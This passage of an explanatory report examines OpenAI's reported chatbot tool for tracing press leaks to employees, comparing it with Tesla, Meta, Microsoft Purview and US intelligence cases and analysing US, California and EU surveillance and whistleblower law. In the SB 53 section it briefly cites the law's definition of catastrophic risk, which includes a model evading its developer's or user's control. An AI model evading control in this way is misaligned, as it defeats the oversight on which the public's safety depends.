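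The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company. Sam Altman had said on 12 September that independent evaluators would get continuing access similar to an employee's, and the researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to back out. OpenAI continued its work with METR. In mid-November it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

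Those agreements should make some future disputes less likely, because an employee can check whether a subject falls within the evaluator's scope. They don't necessarily tell the employee what to do when an evaluator asks about something just outside it. Korbak and colleagues had also asked for guidance on this, through clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

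## How do other employers look for leakers?

Many organisations assume they will never find the source of a leak, according to Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026), although workplaces now keep more records than ever. Employers searched such records for leakers long before chatbots could read them. In an early case at the carmaker Tesla, the decisive record may have come from a printer.

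### Printer logs and altered emails at Tesla

In 2008 the Silicon Valley blog Valleywag published a letter from a "Tesla insider" revealing that the company had only about $9 million in cash. Four days later, an employee apologised for writing it. The Intercept (2022) compared differing accounts of how Tesla identified this person.

Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Elon Musk describes how Musk searched Tesla's printer logs for the source of a leaked letter. He retyped the letter, printed it and looked for anyone else who had printed a document of the same size. Size is a crude clue because most one-page letters are about the same size, but Tesla had fewer than 400 employees, and perhaps only a handful had printed anything similar that week.

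Musk later gave a different explanation on Twitter. He said Tesla had sent everyone what looked like the same email, with either one or two spaces between sentences in a pattern unique to each recipient. Since each gap has two options, an email with *n* gaps can have 2ⁿ versions. Nine gaps give 512 versions, more than enough for Tesla at the time. A company of 4,000 people would need 12 gaps.

Musk's explanation is hard to reconcile with the leak. The employee wrote the letter, so Tesla couldn't have coded its spacing in advance. Coded spacing might have worked if the letter quoted a company email, or if Musk sent the coded emails afterwards and one of them leaked within four days, but The Intercept mentions neither. The Sunday Times and Gawker reported that the investigation used fingerprints from a printout near a copier, but didn't explain how Tesla matched them to anyone. The printer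 logs are probably the most plausible explanation of the three.

Musk reportedly did try altered copies on another occasion. According to a 2009 Gawker article, he sent each Tesla employee a slightly different version of an email that he expected to reach the press, with "I am" in some copies and "I'm" in others. Tesla's top lawyer then apparently forwarded his own copy to the whole company, so employees could leak that version instead of their own, or compare the two and see what Musk was doing.

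An altered copy that leaks in full is much stronger evidence than an access list because it points to one recipient, though someone else may have photographed that recipient's screen. But the employer has to prepare the copies before anything leaks, and the article has to reproduce enough of the text. If an email to 4,000 people contained 12 details that each had two versions, and a newspaper printed only three of them, about 4,000/2³ = 500 recipients would still match. The reported OpenAI tool could work on a leak that nobody expected and on a story in the reporter's own words, but it would usually produce a list of people rather than one name.

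### Meta's warning and the dismissals that followed

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained at a staff meeting that everything he said leaked, and a recording reportedly reached the news site 404 Media. Guy Rosen, the chief information security officer, then warned employees in a memo that Meta would take action against leakers, "including termination", and had recently dismissed some. Someone promptly gave the memo to The Verge, according to Pringle's *Meta said it would fire staff who leaked company intel* (2025).

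Shibu (2025) reports in *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information* that by 27 February Meta had fired about 20 people for sharing confidential information with the press and others outside the company. Meta told Quartz that it fired them after an investigation and expected to fire more people. It said its policy forbade leaks "no matter the intent".

Meta didn't disclose what the 20 had leaked or who received it, and neither Pringle nor Quartz reported how the company had identified them. One clue is that, according to Rosen's memo, employees dismissed earlier had leaked information and "exfiltrated sensitive documents", meaning they had taken files out of the company's systems. Copying files usually leaves a record, unlike describing a meeting to a reporter over the phone. So Meta may have caught the people who were easiest to catch, not necessarily those supplying the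 stories that annoyed Zuckerberg.

Meta also stopped letting employees vote on which questions Zuckerberg should answer at meetings or comment in a chat during presentations, The New York Times reported. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, told staff that leaking to put pressure on managers was more likely to have the opposite effect. The warning didn't deter whoever leaked the memo, but it's harder to know whether the dismissals reduced leaks, since nobody outside Meta has a count from before and after.

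### What does insider-risk software measure?

Employers can also buy software that monitors for leaks and theft. Microsoft sells a program called Insider Risk Management as part of Purview, its range of products for protecting company data. The program gives employees risk scores based on what they do with files, devices and messages.

An administrator first has to choose which activities the program should monitor, because Microsoft turns them all off by default. The program then waits for a triggering event before it scores anyone. For example, the personnel system might report that an employee is leaving, or a filter might raise a serious alert about a sensitive document in an email. Signals that can then raise the employee's score include:

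- copying files to a USB stick or a personal cloud account, or sharing them with outsiders
- trying to enter a restricted area, according to badge records
- typing confidential information into an AI app
- sending messages that suggest stress or conflict at work, such as emotional outbursts or "failure to take criticism"

The employer sets thresholds for many of these. In one of Microsoft's examples, 10 events a day in SharePoint, its document-sharing service, tend to produce a low-severity alert and 30 a high-severity one. The program can also add up everything an employee has sent out over 30 days and compare the total with the norm for people in similar jobs. That should help it avoid flagging a salesperson who emails customers all day.

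Some of the optional settings can raise a person's score for being senior, managing many people or handling an unusual amount of sensitive material. These settings make sense as a measure of how much damage a person could do, but they aren't evidence that the person has done any. In the invented company with the delayed voice assistant, the 12 people who could open all three files were mostly senior, so the software could raise their scores for the same reason they were on the list.

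Like the detectors that researchers have tested, the program is much better suited to catching someone who takes files than someone who talks. An employee who sends 30 documents to a private account to use in job applications would probably score highly, even if they had never met a journalist.

Microsoft uses language models in several parts of this process. Its documentation mentions classifiers based on these models that read messages. An AI agent sorts alerts into "Needs attention" and "Less urgent", and Microsoft says the number of open cases against a person can affect the order. An employee could therefore move up the queue before anyone has decided whether the first suspicion was right. MSlotwinski (2026) announced in *Introducing a faster, more intelligent, end-to-end insider risk investigation experience* that the agent would also reason over activity logs in several steps. It shows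 analysts a person's job, past alerts and last working day. Analysts can also ask a chatbot to summarise what someone did to raise their risk, according to Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents*.

### Does the software hide people's names?

By default, the program replaces names with pseudonyms. An analyst looking into Grace Taylor, the employee in Microsoft's example, would see only "AnonIS8-988". Alerts and cases also use pseudonyms, so opening a case doesn't reveal the name. An administrator can turn pseudonyms off, but that reveals the names of everyone the program has flagged.

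The protection has some large gaps. The dashboard of the agent that ranks alerts shows real names even when the setting is on, so an analyst who starts there already knows who the suspects are. Some exports also include names, and the program doesn't remove names from the files an investigator reads.

Microsoft's privacy guide also describes a system in which the people who write monitoring policies can't open alerts, and investigators can't normally change the policies. A separate log records what administrators do, including when they look at someone's activity. These controls would suit a leak-tracing tool, because an investigator could check that a passage matched the article, and compare the dates, before learning which 12 people were on the list. Nobody has reported whether OpenAI's tool works this way.

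### Searching for meaning with Microsoft's software

Another Purview product, Data Security Investigations, is much closer to the tool that OpenAI reportedly uses. It uses embeddings to search emails, documents and chat messages by meaning. It went on general sale on 26 January 2026, about two weeks before The Information's report. According to Microsoft's documentation, the product relies partly on models from the Azure OpenAI Service, so other companies may already be using OpenAI's technology to search their staff's messages.

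*Microsoft Purview Data Security Investigations is now generally available* (Athanasiou, 2026) suggests uses for the tool that include assessing a data leak and finding out who opened classified documents after someone shared them by accident. Athanasiou doesn't mention tracing the source of a newspaper article. But a customer could describe a leaked fact in the search box, find the documents that contain it and then check the activity logs, which is close to the procedure that OpenAI's security team reportedly follows.

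Microsoft's product differs in some practical ways. An investigator has to choose which material to include, and each investigation can hold only a limited amount. The product can't search images that contain no readable text. Microsoft also warns customers not to let the software make decisions alone.

In Microsoft's cost estimates for the product's preview version, searching by meaning used far less computing than having a model read everything. Once the software had prepared the data, searching 10 gigabytes used about 3.1 computing units. Having AI sort one gigabyte into categories used 1,470 units, and closely examining only 5 megabytes used 13.

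### AI and the US intelligence agencies

In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that a team working for Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, had sought emails and chat logs from the CIA, the National Security Agency and other spy agencies. The team reportedly planned to analyse them with AI. *Director's Initiatives Group (DIG)*, a page from Gabbard's office (ODNI), lists exposing unauthorised disclosures of classified intelligence among the team's tasks. However, Marcus writes in *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails* that the Post's unnamed sources described an effort to find officials who opposed President Trump's agenda, and said it had not yet succeeded. A spokesperson for Gabbard disputed the report.

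Six Democratic members of Congress asked the office's inspector general to investigate. According to *Reps. Lofgren, Raskin, & Dem Colleagues Demand Answers* (2025), from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, they objected to the use of unreliable AI tools to scan messages for disloyalty. They also asked what would stop those tools from combining data that the agencies had to keep separate. The members relied on the Post's article, so their letter isn't additional evidence that the plan existed.

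Looking for disloyalty is very different from tracing the source of a story. A leak investigator has a published fact and can check whether a document contains it. Someone looking for disloyal officials has to decide which opinions count as disloyal, and a model would then be judging people by what they wrote to colleagues. But the same software could do both, because a search tool that can find messages about a lease in Denmark can also find messages that criticise the chief executive.

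Gabbard said in February 2026 that she had wound the team down. *Exclusive-Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force* (Reuters, 2026) cites two sources who said missteps had influenced the decision, including wrongly linking a federal security worker to the pipe bombs left in Washington on the eve of the January 2021 Capitol riot. Gabbard's office denied any mistake and said it had a legal duty to pass on a whistleblower's allegation. Reuters didn't report that AI had played a part.

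The office did act against alleged leakers in other ways. Marcus reported that in May 2025 it fired senior officials at the National Intelligence Council over alleged leaks to the media. ODNI says it has also referred leak cases to the Justice Department for criminal investigation. Neither account mentions AI.

### What is new about OpenAI's reported tool?

No widely covered report seems to describe another AI company using a chatbot to trace press leaks. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic, Google and xAI don't do so, because the public knows about OpenAI's tool only through one person who spoke to one reporter. Meta also develops AI, but the accounts of its 2025 dismissals don't say that it used AI to find leakers.

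| Case | What starts the search | What the employer searches | What points to a person | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's printer logs, by Vance's account | A published letter | Records of print jobs | A document of similar size | The writer apologised |
| Tesla's reworded emails | A trap set in advance | The text that leaks | Wording unique to one copy | A lawyer's forwarded copy spoiled it |
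| Meta, 2025 | Repeated leaks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | About 20 dismissals |
| Gabbard's team | Reported suspicion of officials | Emails and chat logs, if it could get them | AI analysis, as planned | Gabbard wound the team down |
| Microsoft's Insider Risk Management | An event such as a resignation | Activity records and messages | A risk score | Up to the employer |
| OpenAI's reported tool | A news story | Documents, Slack and email | Access to matching files or channels | Unknown |

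Each part of the reported tool has a precedent. If Vance is right, Musk also started from the published text in 2008, but could compare only its size with the company's records. Microsoft's customers can already search by meaning. The new part is combining them, so a security team can paste in a news story and search the company's written conversations for the facts in it, at little cost each time.

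Tesla had to send every employee a different email, and its trap failed when one message was forwarded. A search that starts from an article needs no preparation beyond an archive that the company may already keep for other reasons, and employees would have no obvious way to notice the search. Other employers could already be doing this with software they bought to look for stolen files.

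## Is it legal to search employees' messages this way?

Searching employees' messages this way is usually legal in the United States if the messages are in the company's own accounts. Federal law gives private employers wide freedom to search company Slack and email, whether a person or a chatbot reads the messages. California has begun to regulate what employers do with the results, but its most relevant rules don't start until 2027. European law is much stricter. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on OpenAI's tool, and too little is public about it to settle most of the legal questions.

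### The company's own accounts

The main federal statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Its Wiretap Act provisions restrict intercepting messages, which most courts take to mean catching them in transit. Its Stored Communications Act provisions protect messages in storage, including copies that remain after delivery, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Unlawful Access to Stored Communications*. The reported tool searches messages after a story has appeared, so the storage rules matter more.

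Those rules make it an offence to break into a communications service and read what is stored there. But they exempt conduct authorised by "the person or entity providing" the service (CustomsMobile, *18 USC 2701*), and they let users authorise access to their own messages. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an insurance company had searched an agent's email because it feared he was giving its secrets to competitors. A federal appeals court held that the provider exemption covered the search because the insurer ran the email system.

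OpenAI's Slack messages are on Slack's system, which makes the exemption less obvious. Slack has its own duty of confidentiality because the law, as published by the US government's printing office (GPO, 2010), forbids companies that store messages for the public to "knowingly divulge" them, with some exceptions. A service that only stores messages can disclose them with the customer's consent, but one that carries messages generally needs the consent of the sender or recipient. In *Quon v. Arch Wireless* (2008), the appeals court that covers California held that a pager company had broken the law by giving a city the text messages of a city police officer, even though the city paid for the service. The Supreme Court later reversed the decision on a different point and didn't review this one.

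Employers avoid the problem by getting consent from their staff, usually through a policy warning that the company may read anything on its systems. OpenAI probably has such a policy, since a former FBI official is in charge of its corporate security, but none of the reports about the tool quotes it. The policy's wording would probably decide the federal question.

### Personal accounts

An employer's permission to search messages normally doesn't cover accounts it doesn't provide. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a fitness company read a former employee's Hotmail messages using a password saved on a work computer. A federal court in New York held that this broke the Stored Communications Act. The company's policy covered its own equipment, but the emails were on Microsoft's servers.

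A company can't simply get messages from an email provider either. After websites published details of an unreleased audio device, Apple demanded that one site's email provider hand over messages that might reveal the source. A California appeals court blocked the demand in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006). *Privacy*, part of a legal guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cites the case for the rule that a civil subpoena can't make a provider hand over the contents of messages. So OpenAI could search a work mailbox for an email to a reporter, but it couldn't use a lawsuit to get the reporter's side of the conversation from Google, though prosecutors have wider powers.

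OpenAI is in an unusual position because it runs ChatGPT, where many of its employees presumably have personal accounts. If ChatGPT counts as a communications service, which is doubtful, OpenAI could claim the Stored Communications Act's provider exemption. Its privacy promises to customers would then limit it more than the Act would. Nobody has reported that the tool searches customers' chats.

### Leaks about pay and working conditions

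The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together to improve their pay or conditions. They may discuss these subjects with each other, and in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court confirmed that the Act also protects appeals for support outside the workplace. Employees can therefore take a pay dispute to a newspaper. They can lose the protection if they attack the company's product without connecting this to a labour dispute, and an employee with a purely personal grievance may not be protected.

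The law excludes supervisors and managers who set policy, whatever their job titles. An OpenAI research lead who can hire or discipline people is probably a supervisor, while a very well-paid engineer without that authority probably isn't.

Employers may observe protected activity that employees carry out openly. But they break the law if they spy on it, or if their words or actions would make employees reasonably believe they are spying. Starting to monitor employees because they have begun to organise is especially risky.

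An employee who tells a newspaper that their company is renting a data centre in Denmark has no claim under this law. But if several OpenAI employees planned in a Slack channel to tell a reporter that staff are angry about limits on selling their shares, the law would protect what they did. A search for the source would be a search for those employees, and firing them would very likely be illegal. If the same article also revealed an unreleased model, OpenAI would have a legitimate reason to investigate that leak, but a poor reason to investigate who described the anger about shares. The legality of the searches therefore depends partly on which stories the security team gives the tool, which is not known.

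For a while, the National Labor Relations Board's chief prosecutor, general counsel Jennifer Abruzzo, wanted to go further. In a memo of 31 October 2022 on electronic monitoring and management by algorithm, she warned that practices including the monitoring of computer activity could deter protected activity, according to the National Law Review. She urged the board to adopt a new framework, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Under her approach, intrusive monitoring would be presumed illegal unless the employer rebutted the presumption, according to Venable's *Acting NLRB GC Cowen Rescinds Multiple Abruzzo-Era Memos* (2025).

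Mondaq's *NLRB Acting General Counsel Rescinds Several Predecessor Memos* reports that William Cowen, the acting general counsel, withdrew the memo on 14 February 2025, citing a backlog of cases. The memo was an argument to the board, not a rule, so withdrawing it didn't change the statute or the board's earlier decisions. DLA Piper (2025) still expected employers to face little or no scrutiny from the board on the subject. The withdrawal matters because employees can't take these cases to court themselves; they file a charge, and the general counsel's office decides whether to prosecute.

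### California's privacy law

California, OpenAI's home state, gives employees additional rights. Since January 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has let employees of larger companies ask what personal information their employer holds about them, get a copy, correct mistakes and sometimes have the information deleted. In principle, an OpenAI employee could ask for anything the tool had produced about them. OpenAI could probably withhold some of it, for example to protect other people's privacy or its lawyers' advice.

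California's constitution also protects privacy against private companies, but the state's courts consider how much privacy the employee could reasonably have expected. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a woman emailed her lawyer from her work account after her employer had warned staff that it might read their messages. An appeals court let the employer use the emails against her. The wording of OpenAI's policy is therefore important here also.

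Newer rules deal with automated systems more directly, and they start at different times:

| Rule | What it does | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy agency's risk assessments | Makes companies weigh the risks of certain uses of personal data | 1 January 2026, with until 31 December 2027 for some existing uses |
| Privacy agency's rules on automated decisions | Gives people notice and certain rights when technology replaces human judgement | 1 January 2027 |
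| AB 1883 | Bans AI surveillance of employees' emotions and the collection of neural data | 1 January 2027, the default date for a new law |
| SB 947 | Requires human checks on discipline and dismissals based on automated systems | 1 July 2027 |

The duty most likely to apply to the tool already is the requirement to conduct a risk assessment. The privacy law treats the contents of someone's email and texts as sensitive information unless the company was the intended recipient, and handling sensitive information generally triggers an assessment. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* also lists some automated processing based on "systematic observation" of employees as a trigger. It's unclear whether searching after each news story is systematic enough, but the rules probably cover the tool anyway because it searches the contents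 of emails.

The deadline for the assessment depends on when OpenAI started using the tool, which isn't known. If the security team was already using it before 2026, the company has until the end of 2027 to finish the assessment. If OpenAI introduced it in January 2026, it should have done the assessment first. Either way, the public might learn little, because companies report to the regulator. By 1 April 2028, they must send the California Privacy Protection Agency a summary and confirm that they did the assessment, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

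The agency may add to these rules. In April 2026, it began early work on additions covering the data of employees and job applicants, but Smart Legal AI's *How California's Latest CCPA Rulemaking Push Affects Employees and Employers* (2026) describes enforceable rules as unlikely before 2027.

### Does a tool that only suggests names count?

It may not be legal under the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. Argento, Gordon and Ray, lawyers at the employment firm Littler, called these the strictest US requirements on employers' use of such technology. But Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that the rules apply only to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. They also apply only when the technology makes a significant decision, such as firing someone.

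Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes an exception for decisions with human involvement. It applies only if the person reviewing the output knows how to interpret it, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An investigator who takes 12 names from the tool, checks the documents and interviews people would easily meet this test, but a manager who suspends whoever is at the top of the list might not. Whether OpenAI qualifies depends on who reviews the tool's suggestions and how, which nobody outside the company knows.

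SB 947 is much broader. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported that he shared the bill author's concerns but found the proposed rules too broad. His veto letter also cited an overlap with the privacy agency's rules, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. Unions then told Newsom that a package of nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported that they won seven of the nine. Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026.

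The new law covers systems whose output employers use to "assist or replace" human decisions, so human review doesn't exempt the tool. To be covered, a system must also produce a simplified output, "including a score, classification, or recommendation", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). The Decoder described the tool as suggesting possible sources of a leak, which sounds very much like a recommendation.

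OpenAI could respond that the tool falls outside the law, which excludes databases and software that manages who can open what. If the tool only finds a matching memo and displays its access list, OpenAI could describe it as a search engine attached to a permissions record. That description would be harder to defend if the tool ranks employees or explains why one of them looks suspicious. It is not known what the tool shows investigators.

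If SB 947 does apply, the employer's duties depend on how much it relies on the system:

- It can't discipline or fire anyone *solely* because of the output.
- If it relies *primarily* on the output, a person must corroborate the decision. The company must also tell the employee in writing that it used the system, and describe the employee's own data if asked.
- If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the company can't use it for the decision.

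The corroboration requirement is weaker than it sounds because a reviewer may use the same data that produced the output, as well as interviews or personnel files. A reviewer might therefore meet the requirement just by confirming that a suspect could open the leaked files, even though everyone else on the list could open them too.

A company can also avoid the notice by treating the tool's output as a lead. If the list prompts an interview and the employee contradicts themselves, the company can say that it fired them over the interview. The law partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. If California's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor brings a case and shows that the company used such a system to make the decision, the company has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The law doesn't let employees sue on their own.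 They can complain to the commissioner, but in a leak investigation they may never find out that the company used a system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is trivial for OpenAI, although a court can also award damages and legal fees.

SB 947 also forbids using these systems to predict that people will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. This could matter a great deal if a leak was about pay, or if another law protected the disclosure. The law does not apply to the October 2026 dismissals, which came nine months before it takes effect.

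### The surveillance bills that shrank

California's legislators also considered restricting the monitoring itself. The May 2026 version of AB 1883 would have stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer that workers were engaging in legally protected activity, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026). That would have seriously hindered employers trying to trace a leak about working conditions. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bans only AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects neural data.

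The reported tool does neither when it matches an article to a document. But an investigator can ask a chatbot anything, including which of 12 people seems angry with the company, which is a request to infer an emotional state. From January 2027, asking that could break the law even if the search that produced the 12 names was legal.

AB 1331 became law on the same day as AB 1883. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored AB 1331, describes it as a ban on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. A third surveillance bill, SB 238, was still in committee when its author cancelled a hearing set for 1 July 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB238*). So California will soon regulate how employers use a list of suspected leakers, but they may still search nearly all their staff's work messages to make one.

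### Europe

OpenAI has offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich, where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, and in London, where British law is still similar. Colleagues in different countries share Slack channels, so a search of the whole company's messages would probably include messages written in Europe. The most important missing fact for these laws is whether OpenAI excludes its European staff from the tool's searches.

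Under the GDPR, an employer needs a lawful basis for handling personal data. Consent, which often suffices in America, rarely qualifies because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their boss. OpenAI would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests". It would have to show that it has a real interest in finding the source, that the search is necessary, and that the employees' rights don't outweigh that interest. It would also have to tell staff what it does with their data.

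The leading case on reading employees' messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), from the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and also covers Britain. A Romanian company had asked Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customers. In 2007 it monitored the account, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée, and fired him for breaking a ban on personal use of company equipment. A smaller panel of the court's judges found no violation of his rights, but its Grand Chamber ruled 11 to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy.

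The judges didn't forbid monitoring, but they held that national courts must check whether the employer warned staff beforehand, how much it read and how many people saw it, whether it had a good enough reason, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. Courts must also consider the consequences for the employee and the safeguards against abuse. Romania's courts had not established whether Bărbulescu knew that his employer might read the *contents* of his messages, and a general ban on personal use was not enough to warn him of that.

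OpenAI has a good case on some of these points. A published article gives it a concrete reason to investigate, and a program that searches 4,000 mailboxes but shows an investigator only three passages arguably intrudes less than a person reading one entire mailbox. Necessity is harder to show, because the security team could start with shared documents and access logs and open direct messages only if those searches failed. A tool that always searches everything skips these steps. The kind of leak also matters, because a stolen research method could justify a search that an embarrassing story about a product launch could not.

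In Europe, an automated suggestion can legally count as a decision, which makes the GDPR harder to avoid than California's privacy rules. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a suspect list could count if OpenAI nearly always acted on it, even if a person signed the dismissal letter. A list that only led to conversations with the people on it probably wouldn't.

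Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers employees' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover reading moods in Slack messages, so California's version may be wider. The Act also classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, or to monitor and evaluate employees' performance and behaviour. Employers must assign competent people to oversee such systems and tell staff before using them.

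OpenAI could try to claim that a tool that fetches documents falls under the exception for AI that only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people, which means evaluating things like their reliability or behaviour. Scoring 60 employees on how likely they are to have leaked a memo about Denmark is almost certainly profiling, but finding the memo isn't.

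Those high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a new date of 2 December 2027 for employment systems. Until the duties start, the main limits on a leak search in the EU are the GDPR and national employment law, which already apply to messages that OpenAI's staff write there.

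## What protects employees who disclose safety problems?

An American company may usually search its own Slack to find out who disclosed something, but it may be illegal to fire or otherwise punish that person if they were reporting a danger to the right official. Access records won't show whether a disclosure was protected, because an engineer who warns the state that a model is dangerous may have opened the same file as one who sells the model's design to a competitor.

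Starting a search from a news story creates another problem, because some stories originate in reports that the law protects. In July 2024, the press described a letter from OpenAI whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments. Senator Chuck Grassley's office had shared a copy, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's NDAs*. A security team that fed such an article into the tool would be looking for people who had written to a regulator and might never have spoken to a journalist.

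No single American law protects all whistleblowers, meaning people who disclose suspected wrongdoing or danger. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. Protection comes from separate statutes, and under each of them it depends heavily on who receives the information.

### California's two laws

The newer one is SB 53, which has regulated developers of the most powerful AI models since January 2026. The text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Their employer can't punish them for a disclosure, or use a contract to prevent one, if they have reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

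- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk".
- The company has broken the law's rules on transparency.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

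The employee can take this information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists.

Early drafts of the law covered every employee, contractor, director and officer. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that amendments in early September 2025 narrowed this coverage. It also reported that the law mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred, but the statute doesn't support this. Three of its four "critical safety incidents" involve actual harm, but that list only determines which employees the law covers. Those employees may report a foreseeable danger even if no harm has occurred.

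It's unclear which employees SB 53 protects, and courts may have to decide. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team.

Everyone else has to rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects all employees, but only when they report a suspected violation of the law. The recipients listed in FindLaw's copy are government and law enforcement agencies, superiors, colleagues with authority to investigate, and public bodies holding an inquiry, and again don't include journalists.

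SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published safety framework or to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks, so any employee can now report such conduct under the older law. This may matter more than the clause on catastrophic risk, because it is far easier for an employee to compare what the company promised with what it did than to estimate whether a model might kill enough people to meet that clause's threshold.

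Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer from punishing someone because it believes they made, or may make, a protected report. If a tool lists 12 possible sources and the company fires one of them because it wrongly concludes that they reported lawbreaking to the attorney general, the mistake probably isn't a defence.

But the section doesn't apply when employers act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, and almost any detailed report about an unreleased model could contain trade secrets. SB 53's protection for covered employees has no such exception. An engineer outside the safety team would therefore be wise to describe the violation without attaching the research.

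### Federal law and the bill in Congress

SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from telling the commission's staff about a possible breach of securities law. It expressly covers enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards.

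A safety problem is not in itself a breach of securities law, but a company could breach that law by telling investors that it tested every model thoroughly when it knew it didn't. The rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it would not cover an employee who took the same evidence to a newspaper.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 addresses a different fear, that the company will sue. It gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents they file under seal in a lawsuit. The Act doesn't stop the employer from firing them, and it doesn't cover reports of a danger that isn't illegal.

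That last gap is the main reason for the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. It sets no minimum number of deaths. It also covers contractors and former employees, whom California's laws leave out or treat less clearly, and no contract could waive its protection. Someone who won a case would get their job back and double their lost pay.

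The bill would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint about Chinese espionage fits that description almost exactly. The bill would have protected him if he had taken the complaint to a regulator or a member of Congress, and probably when he wrote to OpenAI's board. It would not have covered the document he sent to three outside researchers.

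Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial tracker, shows no action on the bill since the day Grassley introduced it, when it was referred to a Senate committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). A draft of a wider AI law includes its own version of the protections. Both the amendment and the draft were still proposals in August.

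### Where Europe protects talking to the press

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is the only one of these laws that sometimes protects disclosures to the public. It covers breaches of EU law in listed fields and, since 2 August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. Employees may go to the authorities without telling the company first.

An employee who goes to a journalist is protected only if they have already reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action, normally within three months. They don't have to report first or wait if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or that the authorities would expose them to retaliation or do little about the breach.

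An OpenAI employee in Dublin or Munich might therefore have a defence that a colleague in San Francisco lacks, even if both gave a reporter the same document. The directive doesn't protect an employee who discloses a danger that involves no breach of relevant EU law.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Does it protect going to a journalist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff who deal with critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | No |
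| California's section 1102.5 | All employees | Suspected violations of law | No |
| SEC rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | No |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone facing a trade-secret claim | Suspected violations of law, in confidence | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors, past and present | AI dangers, security lapses and breaches of federal law | No |
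| EU directive | Workers and contractors, past and present | Breaches of listed EU laws | Sometimes |

### Three invented cases

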